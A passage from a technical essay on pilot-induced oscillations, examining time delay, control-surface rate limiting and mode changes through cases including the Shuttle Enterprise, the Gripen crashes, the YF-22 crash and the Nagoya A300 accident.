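The threshold was close to the real orbiter's delay. The match is not exact, because the simulator added its own lag of about 0.05 seconds in the picture and somewhat more in the motion, and because the task was to follow an aircraft rather than to land. These differences do not affect the comparison within the experiment, since the same people flew the same model in the same task, and they oscillated when the delay was long and stopped when it was short.

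The model also had perfect actuators, with no limit on how fast the control surfaces could move. Enough delay could therefore produce an oscillation even if the elevons never reached their maximum rate. This does not establish that it did so in October 1977.

Two of the five coped better with the delay than the others. The engineer's tracking began to deteriorate at a delay of 0.375 seconds, compared with 0.25 seconds for the other four. Riley and Miller attributed this to the engineer's habit of making short, separate inputs, which made it easier to see the effect of each one. One of the astronauts did something similar and also released the controls whenever the motion began to build up, so this astronaut's runs contained few fully developed oscillations even at long delays.

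The two research pilots and the engineer repeated the test while doing a second task, using the left thumb to hold a wandering audio tone at a constant pitch. For the pilots, oscillations tended to become more frequent at a given delay, or to begin at a shorter one. Apparently, a person with attention to spare can hide part of the effect of a delay.

### Adding delay in flight

NASA also had an aircraft, the F-8 Digital Fly-By-Wire, in which a pilot could add a delay to the controls and then land. It was a single-seat former Navy fighter whose mechanical controls NASA had replaced with computers. *In-Flight Evaluation of Pure Time Delays in Pitch and Roll* (Berry, 1985) describes 16 flights in which four test pilots made 170 evaluations. The F-8 had an inherent delay of about 0.13 seconds between the stick and the control surfaces. The pilots could add between 0.02 and 0.2 seconds to this,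 separately in pitch and roll.

The pilots flew with the engine idling, to imitate the Shuttle's steep approach, and landed on the same 15,000-foot runway. In a normal landing, the pilot could touch down anywhere. In a spot landing, the pilot aimed for the 5,000-foot marker. The hardest version began with the aircraft lined up on the edge of the runway. At 100 feet, with about a mile to go, the pilot had to swerve to the centreline and still touch down at the marker. The pilots also flew in close formation behind another aircraft, as if about to refuel.

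The effect of delay depended on the task. Shafer reports in *In-Flight Simulation Studies at the NASA Dryden Flight Research Facility* that offset landings were about twice as sensitive to delay as straight-in ones, so each added tenth of a second worsened the rating by about twice as many points. In pitch, delay affected the offset spot landing most. In roll, it affected formation flying most in calm air, but landing in turbulence was worse still. One pilot met a crosswind gust near the ground with only 0.06 seconds of added delay and got what he called a "pretty good roll PIO". Another oscillation, in formation with 0.14 seconds added, would stop only if the pilot abandoned the task.

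These results support the explanation based on gain better than a single accident could, because the aircraft and its delay stayed the same from one landing to the next and only the pilot's job changed. However, nobody measured the pilots' gain directly, and the offset landing was more urgent than the normal one but also required an extra manoeuvre close to the ground. The pilots also knew which delay they had selected and usually started at zero and worked upwards, so they may have expected the aircraft to get worse. Berry acknowledges this problem and points out that the ratings agreed well between pilots who didn't know each other's ratings, and also when a pilot repeated a configuration.

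The delay tests in the F-8 were dangerous, and the aircraft had no safety pilot to take over. Shafer mentions that one pilot scraped the tail on the runway while going around for another attempt. NASA's film catalogue *F-8 Digital Fly-By-Wire (DFBW)* lists two views of a pilot-induced oscillation on 18 April 1978, one from a camera on the aircraft's fin and one from a chase plane. Shafer does not date the tail scrape, so it may or may not be the event on film.

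### Input size, surface speed and delay together

The experiments varied delay and task but left out the elevons moving at their top speed, which the flight recordings clearly showed. Smith tried to account for input size, surface speed and delay in one calculation.

Ordinary linear analysis fails once a control surface cannot move as fast as commanded. Smith therefore traced swings of a chosen size and frequency through the control system one component at a time, recording how much each component changed the swing's size and how much it delayed the swing. Smith then worked backwards to the hand controller to find the pilot input that would have produced the swing, and repeated the procedure for inputs of 5, 10 and 15 degrees and for delays of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 seconds.

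The elevons kept up with inputs of 5 degrees at every relevant frequency. They fell behind inputs of 10 degrees from about 3 or 3.5 rad/s upwards, and inputs of 15 degrees from about 2 rad/s. Haise's inputs were more than 20 degrees from peak to peak, or about 10 degrees either way, at 3 to 3.5 rad/s. This put him almost exactly at the elevons' limit, and inputs half as large would have stayed clear of it. Smith calculated that saturation beyond the limit added about 50 degrees of lag to the orbiter's pitch rate, and about 70 degrees to its pitch attitude at the largest inputs.

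Smith then asked how much gain a pilot would need to sustain an oscillation. An added delay of only 0.1 seconds cut that critical gain by at least half, more than enough to eliminate a gain margin of 1.5. Larger inputs also lowered the critical gain, mainly because of the shape of the controller's response rather than the speed of the elevons. The designers had made the response parabolic, so that the orbiter reacted gently to small movements and disproportionately to large ones. A pilot who moved the controller further to fight a growing swing therefore got more pitch rate for each degree of movement, which raised the gain of the loop. Powers reports that oscillations in simulations of the orbiter almost never grew slowly and quickly became violent once they began to grow.

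Smith treats the elevons' limited speed as an essential part of the event. But Teper and colleagues left it out of their calculation, still reproduced the observed frequencies, and concluded that it played little, if any, part in the pitch oscillation.

A rough check on the flight data suggests that the rate limit added some lag, but less than the full amount in Smith's calculation. At 0.5 Hz, each half cycle lasts one second, so an elevon moving constantly at the limit of 20 degrees per second would travel 20 degrees from peak to peak. The average was about 15, so the elevons were evidently at their limit for part of each swing but not, on average, for all of it. Together with Riley and Miller's result, this makes delay and gain the likelier cause of the pitch oscillation, which the limit then made worse. The limit mattered much more in roll, because it locked out Haise's commands. After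 studying the flight records, engineers named that lockout as the primary cause of the roll oscillation.

### Why simulators had given little warning

Smith mentions an earlier analysis of the orbiter's aerodynamics that had predicted a tendency to oscillate in pitch. But most early landing studies used a simulator with a fixed cockpit and an undemanding task, and showed little sign of trouble.

NASA then tried to reproduce the oscillation, and *Space Shuttle Pilot-Induced-Oscillation Research Testing* (Powers, 1984) compares the results. One of the best ground-based motion simulators, at NASA's Ames Research Center, produced very little oscillation in simulated landings. Engineers could not tell whether the simulator or its model of the orbiter was wrong, so they put the same model into the Total In-Flight Simulator, a converted transport aircraft with a second cockpit in its nose and computers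 that made it move as the orbiter would. The oscillation appeared when this aircraft flew real approaches to a runway.

A second ground simulator, which could move its cockpit 30 feet up or down, did only slightly better. To bring out the problem in both this simulator and the aircraft, the testers had to add a sideways offset of 150 feet close to the ground and then a strong vertical gust, which made the task harder than a normal landing. Even then, the simulator and the aircraft gave clearly different results for oscillation, although pilots' general handling ratings differed on average by no more than half a point. A team that looked only at the general ratings could have concluded that the ground simulator was accurate.

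Powers attributes the gap to workload and urgency. A pilot in a ground simulator is in no danger if he misjudges the landing, so his gain stays low and the loop's instability does not appear. This explanation fits the F-14 refuelling test, but it is an inference, because the ground simulators also had poorer visual and motion cues and no test separated the two effects.

The Ames simulator and the in-flight simulator agreed well when pilots followed another aircraft closely instead of landing. Engineers could produce the oscillation repeatedly in a fixed cockpit by adjusting the distance to a target and the time allowed until the frequencies matched those from Enterprise, which let them test remedies cheaply. But Powers warns that the method is useful only for an oscillation already seen in flight, because engineers need the flight's frequencies to make the adjustment.

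### What NASA changed

NASA changed the controls and also made the landing easier. Pilots no longer had to hit a fixed spot on the runway. The touchdown point now depended on speed, so an orbiter arriving fast could float further before landing. Haise had been trying to force a fast orbiter down onto a particular spot, which the new procedure made unnecessary. Powers compared the revised landing with the F-8 results and placed it between the low-workload and high-workload tasks.

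Engineers also revised the software so that pitch commands could no longer use all of the elevons' available speed, which always left the pilot some control in roll. They raised the computers' sampling rates and doubled the force needed to move the controller. The extra force discouraged accidental inputs and let pilots notice an oscillation through their hands, which was useful because they could barely feel the orbiter's motion in the cockpit.

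The best-known change was an adaptive stick filter, which estimates how fast the pilot is moving the controller back and forth. As the movements approach the frequency of the oscillation, the filter flattens the parabolic response until, at full effect, the orbiter's reaction is nearly proportional to the movement. This lowers the gain for dangerous large, rapid inputs without changing the response to slow ones. It also adds less lag than an ordinary smoothing filter would have, which mattered because the control loop already had too much. NASA tested two candidate designs in the Total In-Flight Simulator in 1979 and installed one before the first orbital flight.

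The filter adjusted the gain but did not remove the delay. Powers writes that it did not significantly improve the orbiter's handling, but gave some protection against large oscillations near the ground. After the first orbital flight in 1981, crews routinely landed on a 15,000-foot concrete runway. NASA had changed the task, the software and the controller before that flight, so the safe landings are not enough to determine how much the filter contributed.

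## The explanation from control surfaces that cannot keep up

Rate limiting occurs when a control surface moves at its top speed and still falls behind the command. The National Research Council reports extensive rate limiting in most recorded cases of severe oscillation. On Enterprise, rate limiting of the elevons probably worsened a pitch oscillation that had begun for other reasons. In some other aircraft, rate limiting may have started the oscillation.

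Test pilots have long described a "cliff" in an aircraft's handling, where severe oscillations begin without warning, sometimes moments after the aircraft was easy to control. A fixed delay does not explain this well. In the crossover model, gain and delay determine whether a swing grows, regardless of its size, so if a swing of one degree dies away, a swing of ten degrees does too. A pilot who gradually approached the limit of such a loop would also have warning. Ten per cent below the limit, each peak is still about three quarters as high as the one a cycle earlier, so the nose would nod for several seconds after every disturbance. A sudden rise in the pilot's gain could skip this stage. But if a slightly larger stick movement turns good handling into violent motion, some part of the loop probably responds differently to large commands than to small ones.

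The X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft, oscillated severely in 1959 as its pilot raised the nose to land. According to Klyde (2022), in *Pilot-Induced Oscillations and Control Surface Rate Limiting*, linear measures, which ignore the limit on how fast the control surfaces can move, predicted good handling for the X-15. They also put the limit of stability at a much higher frequency than that of the actual oscillation. A slower oscillation implies more lag in the control loop, and Klyde attributes the extra lag to this rate limit.

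### How a surface falls behind

An actuator drives a control surface towards its commanded position, and moves it faster when the gap between the actual and commanded positions is larger. In Klyde's simplified model, the surface's speed in degrees per second is 20 times the gap in degrees, up to a maximum of 40, which it reaches when the gap is 2 degrees. Klyde fed this model smooth back-and-forth commands at 5 rad/s (0.8 Hz) with amplitudes of 5, 9 and 15 degrees. The table adds an amplitude of 30 degrees, and its figures for 15 and 30 degrees come from solving the model's equation.

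| Command, each way | How the surface moves | Surface travel, each way | Delay behind the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | Smoothly, always below top speed | 4.9° | 0.05 s |
| 9° | Almost smoothly, briefly at top speed | 8.7° | 0.05 s |
| 15° | In a triangular wave, mostly at top speed | 11.7° | 0.14 s |
| 30° | In a triangular wave, almost always at top speed | 12.3° | 0.23 s |

With the 5-degree command, the gap never reaches 2 degrees. With the 9-degree command, it slightly exceeds 2 degrees in the middle of each stroke, but the pilot would not notice. With the 15-degree command, the surface moves at 40 degrees per second nearly all the time, so a graph of its position is a zigzag of straight lines. When the command starts to fall, the surface is still below it and keeps rising until the two meet, then reverses.

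Geometry then fixes the lag. Let V be the surface's top speed, and let A and ω be the command's amplitude and frequency. In half a cycle, which lasts π/ω seconds, the surface travels πV/ω degrees, or πV/(2ω) to each side of the centre. If it turns round at a phase angle φ after the command's peak, the command has by then fallen to A·cos φ, so

cos φ = πV/(2Aω)

This formula holds once the surface moves at top speed throughout the cycle. It gives a lag of 33 degrees for the 15-degree command and 65 degrees for the 30-degree command. The actuator's ordinary lag raises these to about 39 and 66 degrees. The formula does not include how fast the actuator responds to small commands. A larger or faster command increases the lag, up to a maximum of 90 degrees.

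From the second row of the table to the third, the command grows by two thirds and the delay nearly triples. Doubling the command after that adds about half a degree of surface travel and another tenth of a second of delay. A pilot who moves the stick further because the aircraft seems slow therefore increases the delay.

### Why the oscillation jumps

Suppose a pilot is holding an aircraft steady with high gain. Small swings die away because the surfaces follow small commands closely. Then a gust or a sudden correction requires the surfaces to move slightly faster than they can. They lag further behind the pilot's commands, which uses up the loop's remaining stability margin. The swing grows, which requires larger commands and adds more lag. If the aircraft stays under control, the swing settles at a large, steady size because the surfaces cannot move any faster. Engineers call this sudden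 shift from a small oscillation to a large one jump resonance. It can happen without any change in the pilot's gain, because the loop is stable only for small swings.

The National Research Council worked through an example with a reacting pilot and the crossover model. The loop became unstable as soon as the commands passed the onset of rate limiting, but only if its phase margin had been less than 20 degrees. Pilots in demanding tasks usually keep 25 to 30 degrees, so the loop had to be unusually tight already. Loops with more margin may have stayed stable partly because a saturated surface also moves less far than commanded, which lowers the loop's gain and offsets part of the added lag. In this example, rate limiting explains why the oscillation starts suddenly, but the oscillation still requires high gain.

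Sudden onset can have causes other than slow control surfaces. Most fly-by-wire aircraft respond gently to small stick movements and more strongly to large ones, which can also produce a cliff. In the council's typical case, the response becomes three times as steep once the stick passes a certain point. Moving the stick a third further than that point raises the average gain by 50 per cent, which uses up a pilot's usual margin.

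### Why the pilot does not feel it

In some older aircraft, the stick was mechanically connected to the hydraulic valve that moved the surface. When the surface reached its top speed, the valve hit a stop and the stick became harder to move. The surface seldom lagged the stick by more than about 2 degrees. Designers of later mechanical systems let the valve travel further, which removed the resistance that had warned the pilot. A fly-by-wire stick has no physical connection to the actuators, so unless the designers add artificial resistance, the pilot can keep commanding movements that the surfaces cannot make.

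The JAS 39 Gripen, a Swedish fighter built by Saab, had such a stick. Springs returned it to the centre, but nothing in it limited how fast the pilot could move it or indicated what the control surfaces were doing. Saab had also made the aircraft aerodynamically unstable, so its computers had to keep moving the same surfaces the pilot used to hold it steady. *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), by Sweden's accident investigation board, Statens haverikommission, describes the handling as practically binary, because the aircraft behaved normally until it became uncontrollable without warning.

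### The two Gripen crashes

The first prototype crashed while landing at Linköping in southern Sweden. A staff bulletin issued the same day, FFV Aerotech's *Haveri med JAS 39 Gripen* (1989), reports that the aircraft touched down at 11.27, veered and overturned, and that the pilot, Lars Rådeström, had minor injuries. The National Research Council mistakenly lists this crash under 1990. The bulletin is from February 1989, the month the Swedish investigators also give for the crash, and a Reuters story from that month, the Los Angeles Times' *Prototype Jet's Crash Renews Debate on Sweden Funding Costly Project*, gives the day as 2 February.

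The investigators attribute both Gripen crashes to defects in the control system, and FlightGlobal classes both as pilot-induced oscillation accidents. The second crash is much more useful for judging the role of rate limiting, because the flight recorders survived and the investigators published a detailed sequence of events.

On 8 August 1993, Rådeström flew the first production Gripen in a display over central Stockholm. As he finished a slow, steep left turn, he pushed the stick to the right to level the wings. He had moved it about as far in that morning's rehearsal, but this time it started 2 degrees to the right of centre. The automatic roll trim had switched off, as designed, because the nose was more than 20 degrees above the oncoming airflow, so he was already holding the stick to the right to stop the left wing from dropping. The movement therefore took the stick briefly to its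 stop. Beyond 5 degrees, the aircraft also responded more strongly to each degree of stick movement. Its roll acceleration was about 25 per cent higher than in the rehearsal, and he felt a great lurch to the right.

He began to correct early, but the aircraft still rolled about 20 degrees past level. His correction, to the left and forwards, drove the control surfaces to their top speed. Because the same surfaces controlled roll and pitch, large roll commands delayed the pitch response too. Saab engineers Kullberg and Elgcrona, quoted by the National Research Council, found that the effective delay between stick and pitch response rose from less than 100 milliseconds to around 800.

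The crossover model illustrates this, although it leaves out the Gripen's instability. With 0.2 seconds of human delay and 0.1 seconds of aircraft delay, the joint gain of pilot and aircraft can reach 5.2 rad/s before the loop becomes unstable. If the aircraft's delay rises to 0.8 seconds, the limit falls to about 1.6 rad/s. A pilot working comfortably at 3.5 rad/s would suddenly be at more than twice the limit without having changed anything.

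Rådeström later told the investigators that the aircraft felt as if it were sitting on top of a ball. The aircraft swung twice in roll and pitch, and he then pulled the stick back hard to return to level flight. The computers' stabilising commands were also late, and at that moment they were driving the nose up too. The nose rose so fast that the control surfaces could not stop it even with the stick fully forward, and the aircraft stalled too low to recover.

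Statens haverikommission estimates that Rådeström lost control about 2.5 seconds after the turn ended and ejected 6.2 seconds after he began to level the wings. The Saab engineers' account gives 5.9 seconds for the ejection, but may measure from a slightly later point. He was unhurt. About 15 people reported injuries, mostly minor, and one woman spent about three weeks in hospital with burns, contrary to the Saab account that nobody on the ground was hurt.

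The aircraft had a warning for saturated surfaces, but it came on one second after Rådeström had begun to pull back, when he no longer had enough control to recover. Engineers had delayed all the aircraft's warnings by about a second to suppress false alarms from certain sensors, and nobody had analysed how the delay would affect each warning. The oscillation became uncontrollable in 2.5 seconds, so a warning that came one second late was of little use.

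### What gradual testing misses

Test teams normally approach a dangerous condition in small steps and stop if the aircraft begins to handle badly. This works if a small step produces a small change. The US Navy's F-14 refuelling test, which Klyde dates to 1990, shows how the method fails when the loop's behaviour changes abruptly.

The Navy wanted to know whether an F-14 crew could refuel in flight or land on a ship after losing both main hydraulic systems. On the backup system, the stabiliser moved at 10 degrees per second instead of 35, but this caused no trouble until the last few feet of the staged approach. When the oscillation began on contact, the pilot immediately cut the engines to idle and extended the speed brakes, but the aircraft still went violently out of control. It damaged the refuelling equipment under the tanker's wing, and a chase plane 500 feet to the side had to turn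 sharply to avoid a collision. On the later flight, the threefold rise in the pilot's stick movements came during a quick attempt to hit the centre of the basket.

A surface that swings at half a cycle per second reaches a peak speed of 10 degrees per second when it moves 3.2 degrees each way, and 35 degrees per second when it moves 11. Suppose that formation flying required 2 degrees of movement and the final stab required 6. The normal stabiliser would follow both closely, but the backup system would follow only the first. Every stage of the approach would stay within the backup's limit, so good results there would not show what happens beyond it. The National Research Council quotes the testers themselves calling gradual testing a "cruel deceiver" for this kind of problem.

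Saab's engineers had come closer to finding the Gripen's problem. While testing an earlier version of the software in a simulator, an engineer made the aircraft stall and go out of control with a few full movements of the stick. A test pilot repeated this with more difficulty and judged the margin sufficient. The engineer's report was marked "No action". A review group noted that this kind of stick movement was unlike the tight control of a precision task and so was a poor measure of any tendency to oscillate. The assessment was based on the assumption that pilots do not normally fly like that, but a pilot caught in an oscillation does make large, rapid reversals of the stick.

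Simulators had a further weakness. Saab compared landings in flight with landings in a fixed-cockpit simulator, in similar turbulence. All three test pilots, a small sample, moved the stick less in the simulator. On Saab's measure of stick activity, one scored 14 in flight and 10 in the simulator, another 24 and 7, and the third 11 and 2. Rate limiting depends on the size and speed of commands, so a simulator that encourages small commands can make an aircraft with slow surfaces look safe.

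### Cause or consequence

Any swing that grows large enough will drive the surfaces to their top speed, so finding them at that speed at the end of an oscillation does not show how it started. Many engineers have held that excessive delay starts the oscillation and that rate limiting worsens it later. In Riley and Miller's Shuttle simulator, pilots oscillated even though the actuators had no speed limit, which supports this view. The National Research Council accepts that rate limiting can aggravate the effects of delay, but objects that this view rests on analogies with linear systems. In 1997, it thought engineers had paid too little attention to rate limiting as an initial cause, "despite compelling evidence" that included the F-14 test and separate German and American studies of jump resonance.

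After the crashes of the early 1990s, some engineers suspected that rate limiting triggered most oscillations in fly-by-wire aircraft. Klyde, who took part in the research that followed, reports that rate limiting can trigger an oscillation or result from one, and that severe rate limiting can also occur without any oscillation. This last case had occurred in the Gripen a few months before the Stockholm crash. Pilots evaluating the aircraft in the spring of 1993 set off the saturation warning during hard manoeuvres, including rolls at low speed. They noticed no loss of handling quality, found the warning a nuisance, and recommended changing its threshold or removing it.

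Saab's own simulations had given a very different impression. Engineers increased the turbulence until the pilots' corrections drove the control surfaces to their top speed. Once the surfaces were at that limit for more than about 2 per cent of the time, pilots rated the aircraft worse than 8 on the Cooper-Harper scale, where 10 means uncontrollable. Heavier turbulence also makes flying harder, so the rate limit may not account for the whole decline. The two results are compatible if saturation mainly degrades control when a pilot has to make continuous, precise corrections, since in a single hard roll the pilot can wait for the aircraft to catch up.

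The timing of saturation is better evidence of an oscillation's cause than the fact that it occurred. In the Stockholm crash, the surfaces reached their rate limits during the first large stick movements, before the oscillation had developed, and the aircraft's delay until then had been short. This makes rate limiting a more likely initial cause than ordinary delay, although the unexpectedly fast roll had prompted those movements. The F-14 case is weaker evidence for rate limiting, because the pilot's gain rose at the same moment. Enterprise better supports the older explanation, ordinary delay, because it had a delay of about a quarter of a second before its elevons saturated. The surfaces of the YF-22 that crashed in 1992 also reached their rate limits, but its control system had changed in other ways too.

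Later mathematical work confirms that when control surfaces saturate, small disturbances to steady flight can all die away while a large enough one leads to a permanent oscillation. Andrievsky, Kudryashova and colleagues (2017), in *Hidden attractors in aircraft control systems with saturated inputs*, studied what they call hidden oscillations, which can continue indefinitely but never start from a state close to equilibrium. They found them in a model of an unstable aircraft with a rate-limited actuator, and in a model of the X-15 with a pilot whose delay was 0.2 seconds. The simulated pilot never adapts or lets go, so the result shows that such an oscillation is possible, not that one occurred in 1959.

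Andrievsky and colleagues also question some of the calculations behind the theory of jump resonance. Engineers usually replace the distorted motion of a saturated surface with the smooth wave that resembles it most closely, but this approximation can predict oscillations that do not exist and miss some that do. Simple simulation is unreliable too, because a run that starts close to steady flight returns to it without showing the oscillation. Their own method starts with a weakened version of the nonlinearity, for which the oscillation is easy to find. They then strengthen the nonlinearity in small steps, starting each run where the previous one ended so that they can follow the oscillation. The F-14 team also worked in steps, but started each one from steady flight.

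## The explanation from a change the pilot does not know of

Pilots match their gain to the aircraft they are flying, but they need time to do it. If the aircraft's response changes mid-flight, the pilot's gain will suit the old response for a while. The National Research Council calls this "post-transition retention of pre-transition behavior". The loop can become unstable the moment the change takes effect, even if the pilot is calm, the delay is ordinary and the control surfaces are fast enough.

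Fly-by-wire aircraft offer many opportunities for such a change. In some, pulling the stick normally commands a change in flight path, but during landing it commands a position of the elevator, the hinged surface at the tail that pitches the aircraft. Designers switch modes like this to make each task easier, and mostly they succeed. But the switch can depend on many conditions, and the pilot may not know them all. The council argues that when the automation is too complex to grasp fully, pilots form a rough understanding of it from normal flights, and that this understanding can mislead them in an emergency.

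### The YF-22 crash of 1992

The YF-22 was the prototype of the US Air Force's F-22 fighter. Its engine nozzles could tilt the exhaust up or down to help pitch the nose, a technique called thrust vectoring. The designers had developed the thrust-vectoring settings mainly for high altitudes and steep angles to the airflow, where a pilot may need to get the nose down quickly.

On 25 April 1992, Lockheed's test pilot Thomas Morgenfeld returned to Edwards Air Force Base after a test flight and made two low passes over the runway for photographers. At the end of the first, he selected full thrust without afterburner, raised the landing gear and climbed away normally. At the end of the second, about two minutes later, he raised the gear again but used the afterburner. Thrust vectoring was on during both passes. At about 40 feet and 175 knots, roughly a second after he raised the gear handle, the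 nose began to pitch up and down. After four or five swings, the aircraft hit the runway and slid 8,000 feet in flames. Morgenfeld escaped safely.

Investigators found that nothing on the aircraft had failed. Raising the gear had switched the flight computer to different stick settings. The stick moved only about a quarter of an inch forwards and half an inch back, and *Report Pinpoints Factors Leading to YF-22 Crash* (Dornheim, 1992) gives the pitch rates it commanded at each end of that travel.

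| Stick position | Gear down, vectoring off | Gear up, vectoring on | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully forward | 2.6° per second, nose down | 10.5° per second, nose down | 4.0 |
| Fully back | 5.25° per second, nose up | 17.1° per second, nose up | 3.3 |

The ratio was smaller for many of the movements in between. After allowing for other factors, the investigators calculated that the aircraft became 23 to 155 per cent more sensitive when the gear handle went up, depending on the pitch rate the pilot was commanding.

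The crossover model shows how a jump of this size affects a pilot in a demanding task. We can use the earlier example, with a 0.3-second delay and a gain margin of 1.5, and assume that the pilot keeps moving the stick exactly as before.

| Rise in the aircraft's sensitivity | Joint gain | Gain margin left | Each peak compared with the one a cycle earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 rad/s | 1.5 | About a quarter of the size |
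| 23 per cent | 4.3 rad/s | 1.2 | Just over half the size |
| 50 per cent | 5.2 rad/s | 1.0 | The same size |
| 100 per cent | 7.0 rad/s | 0.75 | 2.2 times the size |
| 155 per cent | 8.9 rad/s | 0.6 | 3.9 times the size |

The delay is 0.3 seconds in every row. At the bottom of the range the investigators calculated, the loop stays stable, though disturbances take longer to die away. At the top, a swing of one degree would grow to 15 degrees within two cycles, or about two seconds. To restore the old margin, the pilot would have to make every correction about 60 per cent smaller, and would have to discover the need for this while the nose was already moving. A longer delay would have the same effect only if it reached nearly 0.8 seconds.

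These figures come from a simple model that uses the delay of a well-behaved example aircraft, so they do not reconstruct the crash. The model also leaves out the limit on how fast the control surfaces can move, which mattered a great deal once the swing had begun.

### What started the swing

If the change in settings were enough to cause the oscillation, the first pass should have ended as the second did. According to Dornheim, Morgenfeld had made four earlier go-arounds with thrust vectoring on, and none produced an oscillation. The afterburner was new, but it added only 14 per cent to the nozzles' power to pitch the aircraft, and the investigators ruled it out as a factor. They concentrated on the stick's position. On the second pass, Morgenfeld held the stick fully forward for about 0.2 seconds just as the gear handle went up.

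The designers expected that a sudden change of settings might jerk the tail, so they added software to prevent it. When the settings changed, the software added an opposite command that kept the surfaces where they were, then removed it gradually over four seconds. With the stick fully forward, the new settings called for a much faster nose-down rotation than the old ones, so the software added a nose-up command of about 8 degrees per second. When Morgenfeld released the stick, his own command disappeared, but a nose-up command of 6 or 7 degrees per second remained, more than he could have produced on the landing settings by pulling the stick all the way back. The nose rose unexpectedly, and he pushed the stick fully forward for 0.3 seconds to stop it. The sensitive settings were now in force, and the oscillation had begun.

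The change of mode raised the gain of the loop and also caused a jolt that the pilot had to correct at 40 feet. Without the jolt, the YF-22 might have climbed away safely even with the sensitive settings, as it had done two minutes before.

The surfaces soon reached their top speeds, 60 degrees per second for the tail and 40 for the nozzles. The National Research Council puts the frequency of the oscillation at about 0.67 Hz. At that frequency, a tail always moving at top speed would travel 22 degrees each way, and the nozzles 15. The recorded maximums were about 20 and 14 degrees, so both were at or near top speed for almost the entire event. Enterprise's elevons, by comparison, had covered only about three quarters of the possible distance.

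This saturation also slowed the oscillation. Early on, Morgenfeld's stick lagged the aircraft's pitch rate by 0.15 seconds, the tail lagged the stick by 0.05, and the pitch rate lagged the tail by 0.35. The total lag of 0.55 seconds was half the 1.1-second period that the investigators measured at that stage. The saturated surfaces then added about 0.3 seconds of lag. If nothing else had changed, this would have lengthened the period to 1.7 seconds, and Dornheim reports a later period of 1.85.

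The nozzles also moved about 0.1 seconds behind the tail, a phase lag of 24 degrees at 0.67 Hz. But the investigators did not think vectoring itself was the main problem. They judged that the aircraft would have been just as prone to oscillate with the nozzles disconnected and the same settings in the computer.

The pilot's account fits the idea of a mismatch well. Morgenfeld thought something had broken and looked for warning lights. He cancelled the afterburner because it was the one thing he knew he had done differently. Several days later, the recordings of his forward stick movements surprised him. David Moorhouse, who led the engineering evaluation, told Dornheim that "almost by definition, a pilot is not aware he is in a PIO".

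### The restriction and the simulator

The National Research Council writes that test procedures required the team to turn vectoring off at low altitude, because nobody had designed or analysed the control settings for those conditions, and that the team did not comply. Dornheim's account of the investigation suggests that the breach was less clear-cut. The requirement was on the flight's test card but not in the aircraft's flight manual or operating limits. The two lead test engineers regarded it as a leftover from earlier testing, a precaution in case the vectoring system failed near the ground, and would have removed it on request. The flight control engineers did want vectoring off at low altitude, for "flight control reasons", but they issued no formal limit because they knew of no specific danger. Some people in the programme were unaware of the instruction. Morgenfeld therefore had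 little reason to expect the aircraft to handle differently, and the engineers who might have told him had not seen the problem either.

The two sources also differ on the simulator tests after the crash. According to the council, the review team tried to recreate the event with pilots in a fixed-base simulator and failed. Dornheim reports that the same kind of simulator did produce a severe oscillation in a different task. Pilots started with the nose 14 degrees up and had to bring it to 10 degrees with the vectoring settings in force. Doing this aggressively always caused a large, sustained oscillation with a period of 1.4 seconds. When the pilots were gentler, the nose settled. Letting go of the stick quickly stopped even a large oscillation. The accounts are compatible if the simulator could reproduce the instability but not the sequence of events at 40 feet that triggered it.

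That experiment limits what the mismatch can explain, because the result depended on how hard the pilot worked even though the settings stayed the same from run to run. The vectoring settings thus made the aircraft unstable at a lower pilot gain, one that an urgent correction near the ground would easily exceed.

### Taking over from automation

An autopilot can hide a change more thoroughly than a new control mode does, because the pilot is not moving the controls and cannot feel how the aircraft responds. On 31 October 1994, an ATR 72 airliner crashed near Roselawn, Indiana. The National Research Council reports that severe icing is thought to have degraded the aircraft's roll control while the autopilot masked the effect. When the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft no longer behaved as it had when the pilots last flew it by hand, and they never regained stable flight.

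The council also describes a takeover that led to a true oscillation. A Tornado, a European strike aircraft, was following the terrain on autopilot when the autopilot made two movements close to the ground that the pilot misread. The pilot switched off the autopilot and immediately counteracted the movements. The tail surfaces, which controlled both pitch and roll, were soon moving as fast as they could. The software gave priority to pitch, so it did not pass on the pilot's attempts to correct a slow roll. The oscillation ended when the pilot briefly stopped flying the aircraft to search the switch panel by hand.

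#### Nagoya, 1994

China Airlines Flight 140, an Airbus A300-600R, was approaching Nagoya in Japan on 26 April 1994 with the copilot flying by hand. As the aircraft descended through 1,000 feet, the copilot accidentally triggered the go-around lever, according to *Airbus 300B4-622R*, an account by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Thrust increased and the aircraft rose above its approach path, so the copilot pushed the control column forward to descend. The crew then engaged the autopilot. The National Research Council suggests they may have expected it to return the aircraft to the approach path. The autopilot was still in go-around mode and commanded a climb.

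The crew's forward push now moved the elevators to lower the nose, while the autopilot turned the whole horizontal stabiliser to raise it. For a time the two partly cancelled out, so the flight path gave little indication of how far out of balance the aircraft had become. When the pilot disconnected the autopilot and applied thrust to go around, the nose rose to 52.6 degrees, the speed dropped to 78 knots and the aircraft stalled at 1,800 feet. The US accident investigators at the NTSB (1994) wrote to the FAA that August that only 7 of the 271 people on board had survived.

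The Nagoya crash belongs under the wider heading of aircraft-pilot coupling rather than pilot-induced oscillation, because the pilot's and the autopilot's commands did not alternate. Each pushed steadily in one direction, and the imbalance grew until it overwhelmed the elevators. Reaction time does not explain the crash, since a copilot with instant reactions would still have pushed the column forward and the autopilot would still have trimmed against it. A much longer delay did contribute. *A306, vicinity Nagoya Japan, 1994*, an online accident summary, records the investigators' conclusion that the captain made matters worse by taking control late.

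The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) examines both the automatic flight system and the airline's training. FlightGlobal reports that the commission found design flaws in the flight-control computer system, as well as pilot error and poor crew training. The crew tried to overpower the autopilot when they should have disengaged its go-around mode. They could see the approach path and the altitude, but apparently did not understand that their pushing was making the autopilot add more nose-up trim.

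#### The Falcon 900B over Romania, 1999

On 14 September 1999, a Dassault Falcon 900B business jet carrying ten passengers was descending towards Bucharest when it pitched up and down ten times in 24 seconds. The loads reached +4.7 g and −3.26 g, against manoeuvring limits of +2.6 g and −1 g. Passengers not wearing seat belts hit the ceiling and the furniture, and seven died. The Romanian Civil Aviation Inspectorate's *Final Report on the Accident* (2000) shows that the captain was mistaken about two systems.

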